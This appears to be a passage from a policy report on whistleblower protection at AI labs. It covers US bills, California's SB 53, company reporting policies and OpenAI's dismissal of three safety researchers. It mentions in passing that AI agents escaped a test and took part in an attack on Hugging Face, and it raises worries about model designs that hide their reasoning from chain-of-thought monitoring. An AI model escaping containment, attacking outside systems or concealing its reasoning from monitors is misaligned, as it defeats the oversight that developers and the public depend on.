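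Bullock and Arnold also argue that governments need information from whistleblowers, even in industries they already regulate closely. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million each. This is good evidence that insiders have valuable information, but weaker evidence for Grassley's bill, which offers no rewards. Some of the SEC's whistleblowers might have kept quiet if the most they could hope for was to keep their jobs.

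According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill would place little burden on companies because it would only require them to refrain from punishing whistleblowers, not to test anything, publish anything or delay a product. That is mostly right, but a company that dismissed someone for poor work shortly after she made a report would need strong evidence of its reasons. Managers would probably keep more records and take longer over some dismissals. This extra work seems modest, and employers in California already face the same burden of proof when someone reports illegal conduct.

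### Trade secrets

The most serious objection is that a broad whistleblower law could help a disgruntled employee take valuable secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold accept that companies have a legitimate interest in preventing this, but reply that the bill protects only reports of substantial and specific dangers made to the government or to someone inside the company. They acknowledge that it therefore probably does not protect reports of highly speculative harms, or anything an employee tells the media or a watchdog group.

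This deals with the problem of competitors, but a company might still worry about leaks from the government. The bill would let an employee send technical details to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and it has no rules on how members should handle those details. California at least exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. Congress could add similar safeguards without reducing anyone's protection from retaliation.

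The existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers confidential reports to officials about a suspected violation of law. If an employee disclosed a trade secret while reporting a danger that broke no law, her employer could argue that she had no immunity and that the disclosure was not a "lawful act". The argument might well fail, since Congress would be unlikely to protect reports of danger but not the evidence for them. A sentence extending the immunity to these reports would still be useful, and until one is added, an employee should disclose only the technical detail she needs to explain the danger.

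### What the bill would leave unprotected

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the main proposals get most things right but have three important gaps. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises people at AI companies. He also co-wrote *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which likewise found that Grassley's bill already met most of the requirements for a strong law.

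The bill sets no penalty for making staff sign an NDA that appears to forbid protected reports. Its ban on waivers helps only those who know about it, though Bullock and Arnold thought the ban clearly settled the problem of such agreements. Sayidali and colleagues would copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which the regulator can act against a company for imposing such a term, even if the term never silences anyone. They concede that the rule has not stopped companies from writing these agreements, but it gives a regulator a way to find and change them before anyone has to risk her job.

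Unpaid testers would also have no protection, because the bill covers only people whom the employer pays. Labs rely on outside researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, and can respond to an unwelcome finding by closing the researcher's account. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a lab may fairly cut off someone who breaks its terms of service, but they worry that it could use those terms as an excuse to retaliate. A law would therefore have to distinguish fair enforcement from retaliation, perhaps based on whether the lab had tolerated the same conduct from testers who found nothing embarrassing.

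Even a paid tester might not be fully protected. If a lab hires a testing company that pays the tester, the lab may not count as her employer under the bill. If the company fired her at the lab's demand, she could then have a claim against the company but not against the lab.

The remaining gap in Grassley's bill is that it does not mention equity. A court could apply its ban on discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment" to a company that cancels a former employee's shares or keeps her out of a tender offer. But Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative. They suggest adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

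The bill's double back pay does not cover vested equity that a company has cancelled, which could be worth millions of dollars to one employee. The bill also lets a court order "any other appropriate remedy", which could include returning the equity, but the employee would have to persuade the judge.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill has had bipartisan support from the start. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, on the same day that Grassley introduced the Senate version. Bullock and Arnold thought it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, partly because the industry had offered little opposition. Eighteen months later, neither chamber has passed it.

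The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley chairs a different committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in 2025 in support of the bill, according to Grassley's office.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors.

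It is still unclear whether the defence bill will include the amendment. Congress had not settled the bill's final text at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating proposals to add limits on chip exports.

In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, but Legal 500's account does not name an objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month. If Grassley's bill was one of them, a fellow Republican blocked it.

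Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a different bill on 16 September. That bill, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch", according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that such a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software. His objection would have little force against Grassley's bill, which doesn't require anyone to build anything.

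Like the contractor bill, Grassley's will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the committee that handles the bill and that Democratic leaders want an ambitious AI agenda ready for January. A new version should therefore have a better chance of a hearing, but it would still need some Republican votes because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate.

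### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, also released a discussion draft of a much larger AI bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Its whistleblower title would cover the whole industry and would not let employees sign away their rights, but it would protect only people who report a violation of federal law.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect, because California and other states already protect reports of illegal conduct. The bill's whistleblower title would do little for an employee in San Francisco who has found a danger that no law forbids, though it would add more in states with weak laws. Trahan's office indicated it might be willing to fix the defect.

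On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) without the draft's whistleblower title, even though Obernolte had sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill. The FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's main rules on publishing safety information, independent audits and incident reports, and adds a government power to halt dangerous models.

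The omission is odd because the FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for members of the public, including employees, to report incidents to the Department of Commerce. The engineer could use it to report that agents had escaped from a test, but the act would not stop OpenAI from firing her for doing so.

It might still help her indirectly. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. If OpenAI missed that deadline, it would break federal law, and California's Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report breaches of federal law. She could then name a specific legal duty, which she could not do on 4 July.

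### Would federal law displace SB 53's protections?

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state laws on the same subject (a pre-emption clause), so employees could use it alongside their state's protections. Whistleblower groups asked for this in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). They wanted the bill to set a federal minimum "in addition, and never instead of" state rules. They also pointed out that the bill would be less useful if Congress stopped states from regulating AI, since employees would have fewer legal duties to cite.

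The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but leave general laws in place. Its sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws it would override. An employer could cite that list to argue that the Act also overrides SB 53's employee protections.

The employer would probably lose that argument, because a ban on firing someone for making a report is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reporting by companies. California also placed SB 53's employee protections in its Labor Code, separately from the rules on what developers must publish. The same reasoning should apply to the ban on contracts that prevent reporting.

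SB 53's anonymous reporting channel is more vulnerable to preemption, because a company could argue that it is a form of incident reporting. But a court could reasonably keep both the channel and the FRONTIER Act's rules, because the channel carries warnings from staff to their own company, often before any incident has happened, while the Act deals with companies' reports to the government.

Even if all the employee protections survived, they would cover less if federal law displaced SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and misleading statements. Employees would have no breaches of those rules to report, so SB 53 would protect only reports of catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would fill much of the gap in California, because a developer that broke the replacement federal rules would be violating a federal statute.

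For three years, the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expects that courts would consider what a state law does in practice as well as how it is worded. A ban on retaliation might have survived, because it does not tell a company how to train or test a model. But no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to pre-empt state laws, so the outcome is uncertain.

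Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only less strict state laws. This change should preserve SB 53's employee protections, because the federal bill has none that could be stricter. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would also displace SB 53, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. After AI safety advocates criticised the draft, the company said it would revise the wording on pre-emption. It would be safer for the next version to name the state duties it displaces than to override SB 53 as a whole, and safer still to include an explicit exception for employee protections.

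### The engineer's warning under each law and bill

The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer if OpenAI fired her for the email she sent her manager on 4 July. It treats the bills as if they were already in force.

| Law or bill | Is the email protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Not protected | OpenAI's shares are not registered, and she reported no fraud |
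| Dodd-Frank Act | Not protected | She has not reported a securities violation to the SEC |
| False Claims Act | Not protected | She reported no fraud on the government |
| Federal contractor statutes, with or without the 2026 contractor bill | Uncertain | OpenAI could deny that she works for a contractor, or that stolen code endangers health or safety |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Uncertain | Her manager is a permitted recipient, but she needs a law that she could reasonably think OpenAI was breaking |
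| California public-policy claim | Uncertain | She would need to find a fundamental safety policy in existing law |
| California SB 53 | Uncertain | Her job may not qualify, and the danger may be too small unless OpenAI broke its safety framework |
| New York, Illinois and Connecticut laws | Not protected | She works in California |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and UK Employment Rights Act | Not protected | She has an American job and contract |
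| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably protected | She reported a security lapse that could help someone steal a new model |
| Defence-bill amendment | Probably protected | Its protections are nearly identical |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Not protected | She did not report a violation of federal law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not protected | It has no employee protections, though it might strengthen a claim under section 1102.5 |

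Her case under Grassley's bill depends on how a court would interpret the security lapse. Agents that can reach the internet from inside OpenAI's network could send out passwords or code that would help someone steal the model. OpenAI could answer that she was worried about agents escaping rather than about theft. If she believed the risk of theft was real, mentioning it in her email would have strengthened her case.

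The tests were running again by Wednesday 8 July. If she wrote to her manager again that day, she could also argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger it knew about. She would still have to convince a court that the danger was substantial and specific.

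## Choosing whom to tell, and judging a company's reporting policy

An employee who finds a danger can report it to a manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator, Congress, an outside evaluator or the press. A manager can usually fix the problem fastest, and a regulator can act when managers will not. American law gives little or no protection to someone who goes to an evaluator or a journalist. OpenAI has published a full policy on internal reports and Anthropic a partial one, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none by January 2026.

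### Managers, hotlines and the board

A manager can stop a test within minutes and probably understands the logs. But she may have approved the test, and she will know who complained. A report to a manager should be in writing and state the date, the danger and the action requested, because an employee who is later dismissed may have to prove what they said and when.

A hotline takes the concern outside the team and often allows anonymity, but the people who run it still work for the company and may not know technical terms such as "sandbox". The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act for the company rather than the whistleblower. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, quotes this advice and research finding that people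 who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people report internally first. Three-quarters of those who won SEC awards had done so, according to the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, and many other employees never report outside the company. If nine in ten reports were internal and both routes were equally risky, internal reporters would still make up nine in ten retaliation cases.

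A better guide is whether leadership already knows about the problem. AIWI suggests asking how likely senior managers are to be unaware of it, and whether fixing it would suit their commercial aims. A hotline can be very useful if one team has information that another lacks, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. It is less likely to help if executives have already heard the warning and decided to accept the risk.

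The board can overrule the executives or replace them, but it meets only occasionally and relies on them for most of its information. Anthropic is unusual in letting trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of its directors. An employee who writes directly to a director is probably telling "a person with authority" over her, as California law requires, but she should check this with a lawyer first.

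### Regulators and Congress

For someone in California, the state Attorney General is usually the best regulator to start with. Both SB 53 and Labor Code section 1102.5 cover reports to his office, and he can investigate and sue. The SEC is a better choice if the company has misled investors, because a report there brings Dodd-Frank protection and possibly an award. To claim an award anonymously, a whistleblower must file through a lawyer.

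Regulators are slow, and they often cannot tell a whistleblower what they are doing. The engineer had four days between her email and the restart of the tests, and an agency that had never heard of the software service could hardly have acted in that time. She might still report to a regulator to create a dated record and gain protection for the report.

Congress can demand records, hold hearings and embarrass a company, but it cannot fine the company for retaliation or give an employee her job back. Sarbanes-Oxley and the federal contractor statutes expressly protect reports to Congress. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", which may or may not include a senator. Section 1102.5 covers information given to a public body that is conducting an investigation or hearing, so an employee may want to check whether a committee has opened one. She should also ask how the congressional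 office will handle her name and any technical details before sending them, since members of Congress can publish what they receive.

### Outside evaluators and the press

Some labs let independent organisations such as METR test their models or examine their safety practices. These evaluators can recognise a weak test environment and compare it with what the company has told them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. It also warns that employees may censor themselves, and that a reviewer who mishandles sensitive information can create a security risk. A reviewer can recommend changes but usually cannot order them.

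None of the American laws described earlier lists evaluators as recipients of reports, so telling one can be riskier than telling the government. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Anyone who works with an evaluator should get written confirmation of what they may discuss, and with whom.

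A journalist can publicize a danger within days and may be able to keep a source's name secret, but cannot protect the source's job. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they mostly come to the press as a last resort, after an official channel has failed them. American law gives them no extra protection for having tried an official channel first. EU and British law offer more protection, but only under certain conditions.

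OpenAI's guidance on those conditions could mislead its European staff. The EU appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says the law may protect a public disclosure after a report "internally and/or to a competent authority" has brought no appropriate action. But the Whistleblower Directive requires that the report have gone to an authority. An employee in Dublin who relied on OpenAI's wording might go to a newspaper after reporting only internally and find that this condition did not protect her.

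### What to settle before reporting

An employee should see her own lawyer before she takes a serious concern beyond her manager. The company's lawyers do not represent her. She needs to know which law covers her report, whom she can report to under that law, and how long she would have to bring a claim.

Taking documents is a common source of trouble for whistleblowers. OpenAI's policy treats taking its documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law", an exception that is hard for a layperson to apply. The trade-secret immunity does not let an employee copy whatever she likes. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Mary Cafasso, who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files from the defence contractor General Dynamics before bringing a fraud case. The judges thought she had taken far more than whistleblowing could justify.

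An employee can safely keep her own employment contract, equity papers and a dated account of events that leaves out confidential details. She can note the names and locations of other important files in the company's systems so that an agency or a court can demand them later. If her lawyer thinks she needs copies, she should copy only the files that directly support her report.

Anonymity protects an employee from retaliation but can make retaliation harder to prove. If OpenAI dismissed an employee who had reported anonymously, she would have to show that the company knew or suspected she had made the report. She should therefore keep the receipt or case number from the hotline. To stay anonymous, she should use her own device and network and leave out details that only a few people could know.

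### How to judge a company's policy

A useful policy covers dangers as well as illegal conduct, and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It offers anonymity, a way to report without going through an accused manager, and deadlines for a reply. It protects whistleblowers' equity, and the company publishes figures on how people use the policy. A California employer may not adopt a policy that prevents staff from reporting legal violations to an agency, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Any clause that requires staff to get permission before making such a report is therefore a bad sign.

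OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, does well on scope. It lets staff report any good-faith concern that a product or model could harm customers, third parties or society. It covers interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, but mentions former employees only in the EU appendix. Staff can go to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI, which removes the consent requirement that Kohn's clients complained about in 2024.

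OpenAI's Integrity Line takes anonymous reports, and the company says it cannot see metadata that would identify the sender. The Compliance team runs the line. In the 2024 version of the policy, the legal team controlled the process, which created a conflict of interest. Staff can also report misconduct to several other recipients, and OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a case. But AIWI found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders and no right of appeal.

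The main weakness is that OpenAI treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes. For an "AI safety concern", it promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended. In this review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, compliance and technical experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already decided.

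There is a fair argument for this approach, since a compliance officer cannot settle whether a model is safe. Whether the decision-makers had enough information is also a good question, and asking it might have revealed the message board in July. But the lack of a deadline is hard to justify, because dangers can be more urgent than expense fraud.

If the engineer had used the Integrity Line on Sunday 5 July, she might have received only an acknowledgement by Tuesday 7 July and an update by 4 August, even if her report had counted as a misconduct report. The tests restarted by 8 July and the break-in began on 11 July, so she would have needed to mark the report as urgent and keep pressing her manager at the same time.

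The line between the two categories is also unclear. OpenAI treats failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who honestly believes a breach was intentional has good reason to say so, because that entitles her to the more formal process.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes "any adverse action" but does not mention equity or tender offers. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a hostile manager could use to disguise retaliation. The policy may also be hard to enforce because, as AIWI points out, an internal policy does not usually create legal rights by itself, and at-will contracts typically preserve the company's freedom to dismiss people.

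SB 53 fills some of these gaps. The policy omits the law's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, but OpenAI must still provide them for disclosures that the law covers. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, and called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI beforehand, and OpenAI said a revision was already under way.

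### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety policy. Other misconduct is left to policies that were not public. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). This gives staff a clear way to report the officer to someone else, but both recipients are part of the company's leadership.

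The narrow scope has become more awkward since SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, describes the company's anonymous channel as one for potential breaches of the RSP. But Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and that document covers models' hacking abilities. An Anthropic employee with the engineer's concern might not know whether the anonymous channel covers it. SB 53 gives covered employees the right to an anonymous channel, so she should ask which channel applies. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns.

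The other three companies reveal much less. The table is based on OpenAI's policy, AIWI's assessments, and *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

| Company | What it has published | What outsiders know about its scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns; staff, contractors and others who provide services |
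| Anthropic | Partial policy | Breaches of the RSP; employees, directors and apparently research partners |
| Google DeepMind | No policy; Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation | The code covers employees and the extended workforce |
| Meta | No policy; its code of conduct refers to one that outsiders cannot find | The code describes channels and investigations and forbids retaliation; there is a public link to a reporting line |
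| xAI | No policy | The company says staff may tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety" |

A job applicant cannot compare an unpublished policy with a rival's, and an employee has to look it up on the company's own systems, where somebody may notice. Such a policy may still be good, and Google DeepMind and xAI described parts of theirs when the institute surveyed them. The word "imminent" in xAI's statement is worrying because it would exclude a report about a model that seems likely to become dangerous in six months, although the law may protect such a report anyway.

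None of the five companies publishes regular figures on how staff use its reporting channels or what happens to those staff afterwards, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. By contrast, in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The most informative figure would be the share of staff who have left the company a year after making a report. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because a low number may mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the hotline. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review how well its policy works, but has not promised to publish the results.

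A company's published reporting policy is also a poor guide to which laws it will support. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support SB 53.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Nobody has published good figures on how well lab staff understand or trust their company's reporting system. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier labs and reports that "a large share" did not know or understand their company's system, but it gives no sample size or percentages. One respondent to its anonymous survey said that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned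 who had taken the training on whistleblowing, which would discourage people from taking it.

These answers are believable but may not be typical, since people who distrust their employer have more reason to talk to a whistleblower charity. AIWI has since developed a more formal survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It will still depend on volunteers. AIWI does not plan to rank companies.

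### Independent help

AIWI is a nonprofit founded in 2024 and hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German support organisation. It runs a Contact Hub that puts insiders in touch with specialist nonprofits and lawyers who work for free. It also offers insiders grants towards the costs of defending themselves. Lab employees can reach it through the messaging app Signal or an encrypted web form. Another nonprofit, Psst.org, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

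AIWI's Third Opinion service is for people who are not sure they have found a problem. An employee asks a question without revealing confidential information, and independent experts she helped choose answer it anonymously through a secure platform. The engineer could ask whether closing one route to the internet is normally enough to isolate an agent that has already found that route. The experts could not tell her whether OpenAI's repair had worked, because they would not have seen the logs, but they might tell her what else to check.

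These groups have their own interest, because they campaign for stronger whistleblower laws. Transformer reported that an AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies. An employee should speak to one of the lawyers before she gives confidential details to anyone else, because the trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer but not to a charity.

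### Speaking openly in 2026

Many staff have chosen to speak publicly instead. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

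Signing the statement was probably fairly safe, since it contained no company secrets and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In contrast, all four serving OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. That letter criticised their employer's conduct, so the difference does not show that internal critics have become much safer.

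Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted others to make personal statements. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also spoke out under their own names, The Irish Times reported. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Coxon later told a New York City Council hearing that the companies were being "extremely reckless", according to AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

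Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that open objections by staff have achieved a lot for modest effort, because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing talent. The response to Coxon's resignation is some evidence for his view. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. But executives had already signed the July statement, so it is hard to know how much Coxon changed.

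Most of these statements are not protected disclosures, even though newspapers call Coxon a whistleblower. The main American laws do not count the public as a permitted recipient, so a social media post does not qualify. An estimate that AI might kill everyone also does not identify a violation or a specific danger at a particular company. The constitutional right to free speech does not help, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

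California's Labor Code also offers some protection, because it forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court read "political activity" broadly enough to include supporting a cause. Someone fired for signing a petition for AI regulation would therefore have a reasonable argument. The argument would be much weaker for someone fired for accusing her own employer of running careless tests.

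Legal protection can depend on where an employee speaks as well as what she says. New York's Labor Law 740 counts an elected local council as a public body, so a current employee in New York who told the City Council about a substantial and specific danger at her lab might be protected. She probably would not be if she posted the same facts online. Coxon had already resigned when he testified, so he had no job there to lose, but leaving a company does not normally end a confidentiality agreement.

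An employee who wants to post publicly and also report a specific danger should make the report first, keep the two separate, and reveal nothing from the report in the post. If the company fires her after both, it can claim that it did so because of the post, but it would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the post alone.

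## What has happened to people who reported

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say the company punished them for pressing safety concerns or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Two earlier dismissals at the company led to similar disputes. Studies of other industries suggest that retaliation is common, but most cover only famous cases or frauds that came to light.

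### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. They wanted AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers relied on it to work out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

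In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer but write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. These details come from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal investigation.

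Greenblatt was also involved in the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let staff from the evaluator METR, and a Redwood employee contracted to METR, study its models' behaviour from its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak was their technical contact, and he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal. He had warned internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

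On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They had the three unlock their personal phones and found that some had set those chats to delete themselves. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

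### What the company and the researchers say

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Each of them has described the reason the company gave in private.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are good security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
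| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and never shared the company's intellectual property | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

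The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He says he received no details and nothing in writing.

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement. OpenAI also told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

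Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post Korbak wrote while he still worked at OpenAI, saying that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. It also quotes a public post in which Balesni said AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. If OpenAI had wanted to silence critics, it could have acted sooner. But it might tolerate pessimistic posts and still object to staff who helped outsiders examine its systems.

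The main evidence against OpenAI is that its accusation is too vague for the researchers to disprove. OpenAI may have a good reason to say so little, since describing the information could reveal it, and employers are often wary of discussing dismissals. It could still have told the three in writing which rules it accused them of breaking.

The disappearing messages hurt both sides because they may have destroyed the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt. An employee who works with an evaluator should use an approved channel that keeps a record, even if Signal is more secure.

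California generally forbids employers to demand access to personal accounts and messages, but it lets them request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception. Before unlocking her own phone, an employee can ask what the investigators are looking for and whether she may call a lawyer, although the company may treat a refusal as a reason to dismiss her.

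### Whether the contact with METR was a protected disclosure

The conversations with METR and Greenblatt were probably not protected disclosures, even if everything the researchers say is true, because neither SB 53 nor California Labor Code section 1102.5 lists outside evaluators as recipients. Both laws refer to another employee who can investigate the problem, and METR's staff did not work for OpenAI. Despite this, Korbak could argue that METR was acting in place of OpenAI's investigators, since the company had invited it in and made him METR's contact.

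If Korbak could prove that OpenAI had approved every message, its explanation for dismissing him would look weak. But under at-will employment, he would still need to show that a protected report played a part in his firing.

The researchers' warnings inside OpenAI are more promising. A board member and a senior executive probably count as people with authority over Balesni. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of employees SB 53 covers, but safety researchers are the most likely to remain covered.

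A court would then need to know what the warnings said. A proposal that the whole industry should avoid a type of design sounds more like a policy recommendation than a report of danger. The warning would be much stronger if it said that OpenAI was already building such a model, explained how this could lead to a catastrophe, or identified a promise in the company's safety framework that the design would break. Korbak's complaint about METR's access might qualify if he told a manager that restricting METR would lead OpenAI to mislead the public about the attack, but nothing published suggests that he said this.

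The court would also ask who decided on the dismissals and whether they knew about the warnings. If Balesni's August proposal reported a breach of law, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would apply and could help him. OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals would be harder to believe if it had done nothing about colleagues who used Signal to talk to outsiders or kept access to an executive's inbox.

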